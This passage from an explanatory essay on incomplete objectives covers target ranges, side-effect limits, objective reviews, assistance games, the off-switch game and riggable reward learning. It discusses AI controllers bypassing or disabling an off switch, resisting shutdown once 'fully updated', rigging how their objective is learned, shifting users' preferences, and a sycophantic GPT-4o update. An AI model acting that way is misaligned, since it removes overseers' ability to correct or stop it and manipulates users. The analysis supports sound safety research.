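Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted-attribute theorem doesn't apply to a score with a target range, because such a score stops rising once the target is met. Suppose the recommender's score reaches its maximum once ad revenue and engagement quality both reach 5. After that, taking resources from diversity or well-being doesn't raise the score. If the recommender stops there and has wasted no resources, all four attributes could end at 5, for the best possible total of 20.

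However, (5, 5, 7.07, 0) also gets the maximum score, with no well-being and a total of 17.1. So does (5, 5, 0, 0), where the controller has thrown away half its resources and the total is 10. Which of the three outcomes the controller reaches depends on its starting point, its method of search and chance. A bounded target removes the controller's incentive to destroy what the target omits, but doesn't give it a reason to preserve those things.

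The target also has to be modest. If revenue and quality must both reach 7, diversity and well-being cannot both be above 1, so nearly all the pressure of the original objective returns. A controller that maximises its *chance* of being in the range may also keep using resources after it has probably succeeded.

### Language models on balancing tasks

A well-designed target range helps only if the controller follows it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could balance simple quantities over time. Two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each completed ten runs per task, with 100 steps per run. The models received the rules, their full history and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

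In the simplest task, both models had to hold one quantity within 10 units of a target while random changes pushed it up and down, and they mostly succeeded. With two independent quantities, both models sometimes did well for many steps and then drove one quantity far out of range. In one run, GPT-4o mini repeatedly raised its consumption by 5 units, reaching 325 in step 99. By then the quantity was 10,984 units above its target of 100. By the task's formula, that step earned a reward of 325 for consumption and a penalty of 109,840 for excess.

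The models had a separate action for each quantity, so Tinbergen's rule does not explain the failure. They also had a way to stop, since consuming nothing would have let the excess fall slowly.

Another task tested whether a model would balance two totals that could grow without limit. The model could add up to 10 units per step, and each unit added to a total earned less than the one before. A penalty also applied when the totals moved apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began sensibly, then put all 10 units into the first total at every step. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Keeping them equal would have earned about a third more from growth, and the penalty in the last step alone was larger than everything the run had earned from growth. A hint that balance was needed improved results but did not eliminate the failures.

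The models also mismanaged a renewable resource. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too much for the stock to regrow well, while GPT-4o mini harvested too little. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and, in one run, settled into a repeating cycle of harvesting 2, 3 and 4. By the regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 every time without reducing the stock.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser. The comparison fits the direction of some runs, but the harvests of 2, 3 and 4 are too cautious for a maximiser. Consumption of 15, 20, 25, 30 and so on also looks like a text predictor continuing a number sequence, and the paper lists such self-imitation among its possible explanations. Pihlakas and Kuriakose aimed to collect and classify patterns, so they give no failure rates. The models they tested are far behind those of late 2026, so the tests give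 little evidence of how often current systems fail. They do show that a model can manage a target range for dozens of steps and then fail, which a short test would miss.

### Limits on side effects

Limits and target ranges protect only the attributes someone has named. A more ambitious approach is to tell the controller to leave everything else unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this would work if the controller could do it. Their proxy is the person's own utility function, with every unmentioned attribute fixed at its starting value. As long as the controller keeps those attributes constant, the proxy equals true utility in every state the controller can reach, so any increase in the proxy is an equal increase in true utility.

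The result guarantees that any gains are real, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be gains. The recommender starts with its resources fully used. Holding diversity and well-being constant there has the same effect as setting limits of 7, and utility stays at 16. Leaving everything else alone is most useful in a system with slack, where the controller can improve one thing without taking from another.

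Designers could instead allow a limited amount of change. Suppose they measure change as the straight-line distance from the starting state, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the four attributes. The controller again maximises A + B.

| Largest permitted change | A and B, each | C and D, each | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 6.3 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
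| 10 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 18.4 |
| 13.1 or more | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

A moderate cap works well here without anyone deciding how much diversity or well-being matters. But the controller still has to detect changes in both. If the platform keeps no record of well-being, a fall in well-being doesn't count towards the cap. The units also matter, since measuring diversity on a scale of 0 to 1,000 would make tiny changes reach the cap.

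Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider it fundamentally difficult to make a controller avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. One family of methods, which Nayebi's fourth score extends, tries to do this without listing the attributes. The designer picks a range of unrelated goals and penalises actions that change how achievable those goals are. Smashing a machine would make many goals harder to achieve, so it incurs a penalty even if nobody thought to protect the machine. The method fails for harms that do not affect the chosen goals, and it can penalise improvements as heavily as damage. It also needs a baseline. If the baseline is the world as it was, the controller may resist changes that would have happened anyway, such as the small fires that keep fuel from building up in a forest. If the baseline is what would have happened without the controller, someone has to predict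 that.

### Limits that no longer fit

Limits can be wrong from the start or go out of date. The fishing quota of 125 tonnes, for example, led the fish stock to collapse once its growth slowed, even when every boat obeyed the quota.

An outdated limit meant to protect people can do as much harm in the recommender as having no limit. Holding diversity and well-being at 5 each takes 50 units of users' attention. If only 45 units become available, no state satisfies both limits, and the weights the controller puts on them grow without bound. The controller gives up almost all revenue and quality to bring diversity and well-being as close to 5 as it can, which is about 4.7 each. Total utility falls to 9.5, compared with a best possible total of 13.4. It would also be 9.5 with no limits, because the controller would then put everything into revenue and quality.

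The prices give some warning well before the limits become impossible to meet. They were 1 when the limits were right and had nearly doubled by the time the resource had shrunk to 64 units. The warning is useful only if someone is watching the prices and has the authority to change the limits.

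## Revising the objective while the system runs

When limits go out of date, as they did in the recommender once users' attention shrank, someone has to notice and change them. The obvious remedy is to schedule reviews at which a person can replace the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add such reviews to their model and work out when the reviews prevent the losses caused by an incomplete objective.

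### Naming what matters most now

At each review, the person sees how the world has changed, then gives the controller a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the controller off. The proxy can still include only some of the attributes, so the person has to choose which.

The choice depends on each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is how much utility rises per unit of the shared resource used to raise it. In the recommender example, raising an attribute slightly from a level of x uses about 2x units of users' attention per point, so its sensitivity is 1/(2x), which is highest for the attributes at the lowest levels.

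| A, B, C, D | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D | Total utility | Decision at a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 16 | Name A and B |
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 18.8 | Keep A and B |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20 | Stop |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 16 | Name C and D |

The designer's original proxy, revenue plus engagement quality, was the right one until the system reached (5, 5, 5, 5), when the other two attributes had become just as scarce.

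Suppose the controller moves steadily and takes 74 days to go from the first row to the last, passing the best point on day 37. With a review every ten days, the person stops it on day 40, when the total is still almost 20. With a review every 30 days, A and B are still the most sensitive on day 30, so the person lets it run and finds a total of 18.4 on day 60. A person who knew the controller's speed would have stopped it on day 30, when the total was 19.9. If the first review is on day 74, the total is back at 16. If the person then names C and D, the system reverses and returns to (1, 1, 7, 7) after another 74 days. With reviews every 74 days, the person would always see a total of 16, although the total reaches 20 between reviews.

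Reviews don't guarantee protection against a wasteful controller, which could slightly raise revenue, the proxy, while needlessly destroying a great deal of well-being. However short the gap between reviews, the damage could exceed the gain. By Proposition 3, the only safe response to the worst possible controller is to switch it off immediately, which produces no gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an *efficient* controller, which lowers an attribute the proxy omits only when it needs the freed resource for one the proxy includes. They also assume that each further increase in an attribute adds no more utility than the last and takes at least as many resources. By Theorem 3, if the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes, there is a region around the current state in which any rise in the proxy also raises utility. Within that region, the controller moves resources from where they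 add less utility to where they add more. Proposition 4 extends this result to a series of reviews. Each step raises utility if the controller moves slowly enough to stay within the region until the next review.

The guarantee can stop applying before the system reaches its best state. At (4, 4, 4, 7.2), where the total is 19.2, three attributes tie as the most sensitive. If a person can name only two of them, the controller may take resources from the third.

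Proposition 5 removes this obstacle by combining reviews with a ban on side effects. The person names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the controller keeps all the others fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the person could first name revenue and diversity, which would move to 5 each, and then quality and well-being, which would also move to 5. From (4, 4, 4, 7.2), three such steps reach (5, 5, 5, 5). Repeating the procedure always leads to the best total. A late review now only wastes time, because each step stops at the best point for the two named attributes. But the controller still has to leave every unnamed attribute exactly unchanged.

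### What the reviewer has to know

For the reviews to work, the person has to know:

- the current level of every attribute, including those the proxy leaves out
- how much a little more of each would be worth, and how much of the resource it would use
- how far the controller can move before the next review
- that the controller will accept a new proxy or a shutdown

Revising the objective while the system runs requires less than specifying a complete objective, because the reviewer only has to know which attributes matter most at the moment. But reviews don't make an attribute easier to measure. If the reviewer can't observe well-being and the controller reduces it first, the reviewer will keep approving until well-being is zero. A fixed proxy that leaves out only well-being gives the same result.

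### Learning an objective that stays fixed

In an *assistance game*, the controller infers the objective from what a person does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on parameters that only the person knows at the start. The assistant does best by working out those parameters, so it has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction.

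In a standard assistance game, the parameters of the objective are set before the first step and never change. The assistant revises only its estimate of them, so the game cannot represent a person changing their mind. Suppose an assistant estimates a household's preferred temperature by averaging past thermostat settings. After 90 evenings at 68 degrees and 10 at 72, its estimate is 68.4, even if the household now firmly prefers 72. Designers can give recent evidence more weight, but they are then no longer assuming that the objective is fixed.

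Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in the building game Minecraft, where the assistant helped a player build a house from a plan that only the player could see. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for the human expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others.

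These results show that assistance games can work at a useful scale. But the players had a complete plan in front of them, and the assistant knew that the goal was some arrangement of blocks. People rarely have such a plan for a social feed or a fishery.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether an assistant of this kind would let a person turn it off. The assistant is considering an action. It can act immediately and bypass the switch, propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch, or shut itself down, which is worth 0.

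Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10 to the person, and the controller estimates a 60% chance that it is good. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the controller waits, a person who judges correctly will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Leaving the person able to stop the action is therefore worth 4 more than acting immediately.

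| Chance that the action is good | Act immediately | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better when the controller thinks the action could be either good or bad. The benefit comes from the information in the person's decision. If the person decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1 in the first row, and the controller would do better to act.

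The last column shows how fragile this is. In this example, a controller that favours the action will wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the controller is. If the person errs one time in ten, the controller is indifferent at 90% confidence and bypasses the person at 99%. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident controller will also bypass a competent adult.

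Designers can't solve this by making the controller as uncertain as possible about the objective. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the controller was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that differences in information can also remove the incentive to wait, even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a person sees a warning light half the time, and the controller has run a safety test whose result the person can't see. If the test is clean, the action is worth 3 with the light on and 10 with it off. If the test is bad, the action is worth −8 with the light on and 5 with it off. Clean and bad results are equally likely, so a person who sees the light expects the action to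 be worth −2.5 and stops it, for a value of 0. After a clean test, waiting is therefore worth 5 on average, and acting without waiting is worth 6.5. The controller does better by bypassing the switch, unless it can show the person the test result.

The assumption of a single round also matters. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an assistance game (formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL) with 100 rounds, in which one action is worth −1 and another is worth 1. If the person responds to the first proposal by ordering a shutdown, the controller learns that the action is bad. But it does better to stay on, do nothing for that round and propose the other action in the next. Giving the person a separate "wait" signal solves this, because an order to shut down then means that no action is worth taking.

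### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the controller waits because the person knows something it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argues that a capable controller could learn this in other ways, such as by watching people. The game could include a fourth option, in which the controller blocks the switch, investigates and then decides for itself. In the first row of the table, waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. The fourth option is worth 5.5 if the controller's own investigation errs only 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out other sources of information, and that including them could give the controller a reason to disable the switch.

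A controller that has learned all it expects to learn no longer has a reason to defer. This is called the problem of *fully updated deference*. The controller may resist shutdown even earlier, because it can foresee that it will learn more if it stays on.

A controller that stops accepting correction once it has learned its objective may not be a problem if that objective is right. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a case where the objective is wrong. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but doesn't know what the colour is. People try to shut it down. It finds out that the colour is red, and then has nothing left to learn from them. Its starting assumptions ruled out the possibility that people don't want the paperclips at all, so no protest can persuade it.

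The same article reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, whose Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) developed assistance games. Russell replied that the example requires the AI to begin with absurd assumptions. An AI that started with a broad range of possible objectives would remain uncertain, so it would act cautiously and ask permission. Yudkowsky answered that even an uncertain AI will stop asking once further evidence isn't worth the effort of getting it. He said it will then maximise the average of the objectives it considers possible, which may be far from what people want.

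Russell also questioned the option of blocking the switch and investigating. He saw no problem with this if continued observation is guaranteed to be harmless. But if observation might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources, the controller can't be sure people would allow it and so has a reason to ask.

Russell argued that an AI whose objective was 0.1% off could still deliver at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, far more than people would achieve alone. Whether that holds depends on the kind of error. If the recommender gives revenue 10% too much weight but includes all four attributes, the total is 19.98 instead of 20. Leaving out well-being reduces the total to 17.3. Omitting an attribute that could fall further might reduce it much more, even though an objective with such an omission can look almost right.

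According to the article, the exchange ended without agreement on whether the AI could be left with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. Russell's replies are convincing if the controller's starting assumptions are sound. But people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, and the mistake may be in those assumptions. Carey makes this point in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), arguing that a system should accept redirection even if its code contains some errors. MIRI's summary suggests that shutdown should depend on something like one small, verified module rather than on the whole model of what people want.

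Nayebi's ranked scores reward the assistant for waiting even when it is sure of the answer, which is one way to separate deference from uncertainty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* defends a less strict standard, in which the assistant asks only when it is unsure. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. That standard is sensible for mugs, but it relies on the robot detecting when it might be wrong.

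An assistant in an assistance game can keep learning what a person wants, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that it is uncertain only about which utility function the person has, not about whether the person has one. If someone can't rank justice against mercy, more observation won't reveal a hidden ranking.

### Changes of mind and noise

People who review an objective also have to decide which new evidence justifies a revision. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patient descriptions covered eight features, such as life years gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis includes 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons within two weeks. Six of the comparisons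 appeared twice in every session.

When people were given the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes are more than random noise, but noise could produce the same pattern, since a small random variation is more likely to reverse a close decision than an easy one.

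Suppose someone firmly favours one of two patients but names the other 15% of the time. Two answers from different days will then disagree about a quarter of the time, although the person's view hasn't changed. A controller that adopted the latest answer would often revise its objective for no reason. The majority of the last five answers would be wrong less than 3% of the time. But after a real change of mind, the controller would usually need three new answers before it updated its objective, and until then it would pursue the old one.

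Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. They divided people at the median on two measures, how consistently each person answered and how similar that person's models were from one session to the next. That put 147 people in the more stable half on both measures and 153 in the less stable half on both. AI models trained on each person's choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the less stable group.

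The less stable group had a higher error rate, and its error also increased with time since training in three of four comparisons. The increase is better evidence of real change than the higher rate, which could be due to noise alone. Steady noise would keep the error constant, though growing tiredness could also explain the increase.

Many of the more stable participants came to rely on fewer features. If they had worked out what mattered to them, the controller should follow their later answers. If they had become tired and started taking shortcuts, it should keep to the earlier ones. The choices alone don't show which happened, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and doctors might be more consistent.

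### The record of adaptive management

Ecologists have tried for decades to organise reviews like these through adaptive management, which Holling and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed in the 1970s. The guide *Integrating Climate Change Adaptation into Public Health Practice* lists its main elements, beginning with objectives that managers regularly revisit and revise. The other elements include a model of the system, a range of possible actions, and monitoring. Much of adaptive management is therefore feedback rather than revision of the objectives.

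Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, looked back on 25 planning exercises he had taken part in over 20 years. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those were well designed. Most of the rest disappeared or got stuck endlessly refining their computer models.

Walters gave four reasons:

- Agencies kept improving their models as a substitute for testing policies in the field.
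- They considered experiments too expensive or too risky for the environment.
- Managers and researchers protected their existing programmes.
- Conservationists disagreed about what they wanted.

Some disputes are about the objective itself. For instance, restoring an ecosystem would have threatened some endangered species that had done well under the old management. Monitoring can show how restoration would affect such a species, but people still have to decide whether to accept that effect.

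A proposal for sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River shows why field tests are hard to arrange. Walters and a colleague wanted to reduce fishing across the river to see whether the stock would grow. Government biologists preferred a small trial at one or a few spawning sites, which would cost the industry less. Walters argued that a small trial would be misleading, because fish might recolonise abandoned sites only when numbers rose across the whole river. A short or local trial would have missed most of a similar expansion by the river's pink salmon, which grew from a few thousand fish in one upriver tributary in the early 1950s to several million across the upper river by the late 1980s.

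In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) reviewed about 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most had failed, in the sense that nobody carried out the planned experiments. He attributed this to scarce resources for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead complicated programmes. The review is strong evidence that adaptive management is hard to start, but it provides little evidence of how well it works once running.

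Later reviews also found few working programmes. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013) found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, but only 61 that claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data. *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* summarises this as fewer than 1% of studies including monitoring data. The share of projects, about 24%, is a fairer measure, though still low.

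Involving the public does not solve the monitoring problem. Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, notes that California's law on marine protected areas required an adaptive approach, and that many people helped choose the sites. But there was little commitment to monitoring whether the areas worked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme assumes that the reviewer can see every attribute at every review, but the monitoring this requires is what real programmes most often failed to pay for.

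South Africa's Kruger National Park is a long-running exception. In *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning*, Roux, Kingsford and Cockburn (2025) describe how managers used to cull animals, build dams and set fires on a regular schedule to try to achieve a supposedly ideal, stable state. In 1997, after nine months of workshops and discussion, managers, scientists and others agreed on a hierarchy of objectives. It divides a broad vision for the park into more specific objectives, most of which end in measurable targets.

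Many indicators also have upper and lower thresholds. When a reading nears or passes a threshold, managers act or investigate. They can revise the thresholds as they learn more, and they can judge those revisions against the vision, which is more stable. South Africa's parks agency later adopted the approach for all its national parks.

Roux and colleagues, who have worked on such programmes themselves, base their case study on 74 publications and their own experience. The study shows that an organisation can keep reviewing its objectives for more than 25 years, even on a subject as contentious as elephant management. A case study can't establish whether the wildlife did better than it would have under the old methods.

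## When the controller can influence the revision

A controller that deals with people may be able to influence how they revise its objective. If people's answers determine the objective and the controller's actions affect those answers, it can raise its score by steering people towards an objective that is easier to meet. The elephants in Kruger National Park cannot persuade the park's managers to lower their targets in this way.

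### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent recommends. Banking is easier, so the child would score 10 with banking as the objective and 1 with medicine. How far the child can manipulate the result depends on what the parents would say.

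| What the parents would say | Chance of banking if the child asks the mother | Chance of banking if the child asks the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same, with either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Either career, each parent independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother banking, father medicine | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A process for learning an objective is *riggable* if the controller's actions can shift the expected result. In the last row, the child knows what each parent would answer, so the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the objective depends only on facts that the controller cannot change. The process in the first row is uninfluenceable because the parents already agree, so asking either one only reveals the answer.

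In the middle row, choosing a parent doesn't change the odds, so the process is unriggable. But the parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the choice of parent decides the career.

An unriggable process can still allow considerable manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a controller plays in a chess game, and its objective is normally for that side to win. Before the toss, the controller can swap the objectives, so that it scores a point if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that its objective will be a win for White, so the process is unriggable. But if the controller swaps, it can score by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

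Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable process, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But that uninfluenceable process can be very artificial. For the middle row of the table, it includes a world where the child's objective is one and a half times the banking score minus half the medicine score. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance about the chess player.

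### A certain loss on every objective

Riggable processes can also lead a controller to choose a plan that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the mother would say banking, the father would say medicine, and asking the mother loses the controller one point whatever the career.

| Choice | Score if banking is the objective | Score if medicine is the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
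| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher than asking the mother on either objective. But asking the mother makes banking the objective, for a score of 9, while asking the father makes medicine the objective, for a score of 1. The child therefore asks the mother and accepts a guaranteed loss of one point to get the easier objective.

An optimal controller never incurs this loss if the process is unriggable. Not every riggable process leads to the loss, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process would if its candidate objectives were replaced with certain others.

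### The counterfactual remedy

The proposed remedy is to base the objective on what would have happened without the controller's interference. Suppose a controller is instructed to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope. If the instructions refer to the reward someone wrote an hour ago, the controller cannot change it. If they refer to the reward that *will* be in the envelope in an hour, the controller can write its own. If they refer to the reward that *would have been* there in an hour had nobody switched the controller on, writing its own does not change the objective.

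Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on a small grid. Money is one square north of the robot, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 points to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 point to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. An ordinary robot adopts the first answer it hears as its objective, and if it asks nobody, its score is the average of the two objectives. The counterfactual robot's objective is whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. The scores below treat her answer as correct.

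| Parents' answers | Ordinary robot | Score | Counterfactual robot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Independent, either equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer | 5.0 |
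| Always the same, either equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | Does the same | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary robot makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could already predict. The second row is more worrying. The robot could predict that both parents would say medicine, but it avoids asking because hearing the answer would lower its score, and it earns 4.9 by its own count.

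The counterfactual robot does better in the third row largely because of the decision to treat the mother's answer as correct. The second row is stronger evidence, because the parents agree there and the ordinary robot still ignores them.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". They write that an uninfluenceable process "requires that much be sorted out rigorously in advance". With such a process, designers no longer have to state the objective, but they have to state exactly whose answer counts, what counts as asking, and what would have happened otherwise, which brings back much of the difficulty that made revision attractive.

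The counterfactual remedy also has a drawback that the grid doesn't show. It relies on what people would have said if the controller had never run, so it leaves out anything they learned by watching it run. If a platform's staff don't realize that community well-being matters until a feed has damaged it, a purely counterfactual objective will omit what they learned.

### Whose preferences count

An assistance game avoids rigging by assuming that a person's preferences are fixed before the game begins. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and models the preferences as part of the system's state, so the controller's actions can change them.

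Their main example is a user called Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy content or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates seeing this content at −100. Once he has seen it, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates further showings at +100. If the feed stops showing it, his original preferences return. Leaving him alone scores zero. The feed's total score over ten rounds depends on which preferences the designer uses.

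| Preferences used for scoring | Conspiracies in every round | No conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's preferences at the time of each round | 800 | 0 |
| His preferences at the end | 1,000 | 0 |
| His preferences at the start | −1,000 | 0 |

When rounds are scored by Bob's current preferences, changing him loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in each of the other nine, so it raises the total whenever there are at least three rounds. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this kind of scoring, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The assistants in the Google DeepMind drift model held their users back as a side effect, whereas here the controller gains by changing the user.

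Using Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts as a sceptic. But if the designer learns his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the same method keeps him one. If he later loses interest, the best policy by those earlier preferences is to draw him back in against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking him again regularly may not help, because a locked-in Bob will keep asking for more of the same.

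### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what a controller should maximise when preferences can change. The table's third column gives the best policy for Bob over ten rounds if he starts as a sceptic.

| Definition | How the controller is scored | Conspiracies for Bob? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each moment by the preferences held then | Yes | Rewards making people easier to please |
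| Final | Everything by the preferences held at the end | Yes | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Everything by the preferences held at the start | No | Can lock people in |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the controller | No | Can still push people into what they later dislike |
| Constrained real-time | By current preferences, but the controller must leave their natural course unchanged | No | Often allows only inaction |
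| Myopic | By the present moment alone | No | Falls for quick gains and cannot plan |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Unambiguous improvement | Pareto-optimal among policies that every reachable set of preferences rates at least as highly as inaction | No | May allow only inaction |

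Under five of the definitions, the assistant leaves Bob alone, but each of the five has problems in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, and he would never try without help. An assistant scored by his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him working as one even after he comes to hate the life. The natural-shifts definition leads to the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. So does a privileged definition that treats the ambition as correct.

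Myopic scoring rewards clickbait, which gains a click now but loses the reader's trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also lets a controller raise its score by slowly changing people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of systems with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. Suppose the controller is scored at each step by the preferences the person has at that step. If the average long-run score is higher after the change, the controller will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

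Unambiguous improvement is the safest of the eight, because it leaves no version of the person worse off than they would be with no controller. But any possible version can veto an action, so in Bob's case the controller can only do nothing.

No formula that uses only these scores can solve the problem, because whether the influence is acceptable depends on something the scores leave out. A child who hates piano practice at first and then loves it would give the same −100 and +100 as in the conspiracies example, but there the influence is good teaching.

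These small examples show that each definition can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

### Governing preference change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern that influence directly. In their proposal, the controller pursues an estimate of the person's well-being, but only through policies that meet five conditions:

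- The person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values do not come into lasting conflict.
- The person does not regret the result when looking back at the end.
- The person's preferences stay reasonably close to where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- Factual errors that shape the person's preferences do not grow.
- When the controller is unsure what the person wants, it keeps the person's options open.

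Each condition can catch some cases that the others miss. Bob the conspiracy theorist might have no regrets, but the feed has made his beliefs less accurate, which violates the fourth condition. Piano practice doesn't violate it, so the fourth condition distinguishes these two cases even though their scores are identical. Derek's ambition may not rest on a factual error, but he would regret where it led, which violates the second condition.

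The third condition works like a budget. Suppose a user would want half of a feed's videos to be long under the baseline policy, but a new ranking lowers the share they want by one percentage point each week. Kanwal and Tran add up the weekly gaps, so after ten weeks the feed has used 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 points of its budget. If the gap then stays at ten points, the feed uses another ten every week, even though the user's preferences have stopped changing. Over a long enough period, any lasting influence, even a good teacher's, exceeds the budget unless the baseline already includes a teacher.

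A second limit applies to the gap at each step. Kanwal and Tran's formula for this limit measures distance from the baseline, so a ten-point shift reaches it whether the shift takes a week or a year. They nonetheless describe it as a limit on the speed of change.

Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a sketch that leaves open how large the budget should be, how to measure preferences and which baseline to use. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone already on a harmful path, such as addiction. The proposal at least requires designers to state which changes they consider acceptable, but they still have to decide a good deal in advance.

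### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of user approval misleading a developer is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

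OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In an invented example, a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The candid reply wins on the main signal alone, but giving user ratings 30% of the weight puts the flattering reply ahead by 6.9 to 6.8, although nobody decided to reward flattery.

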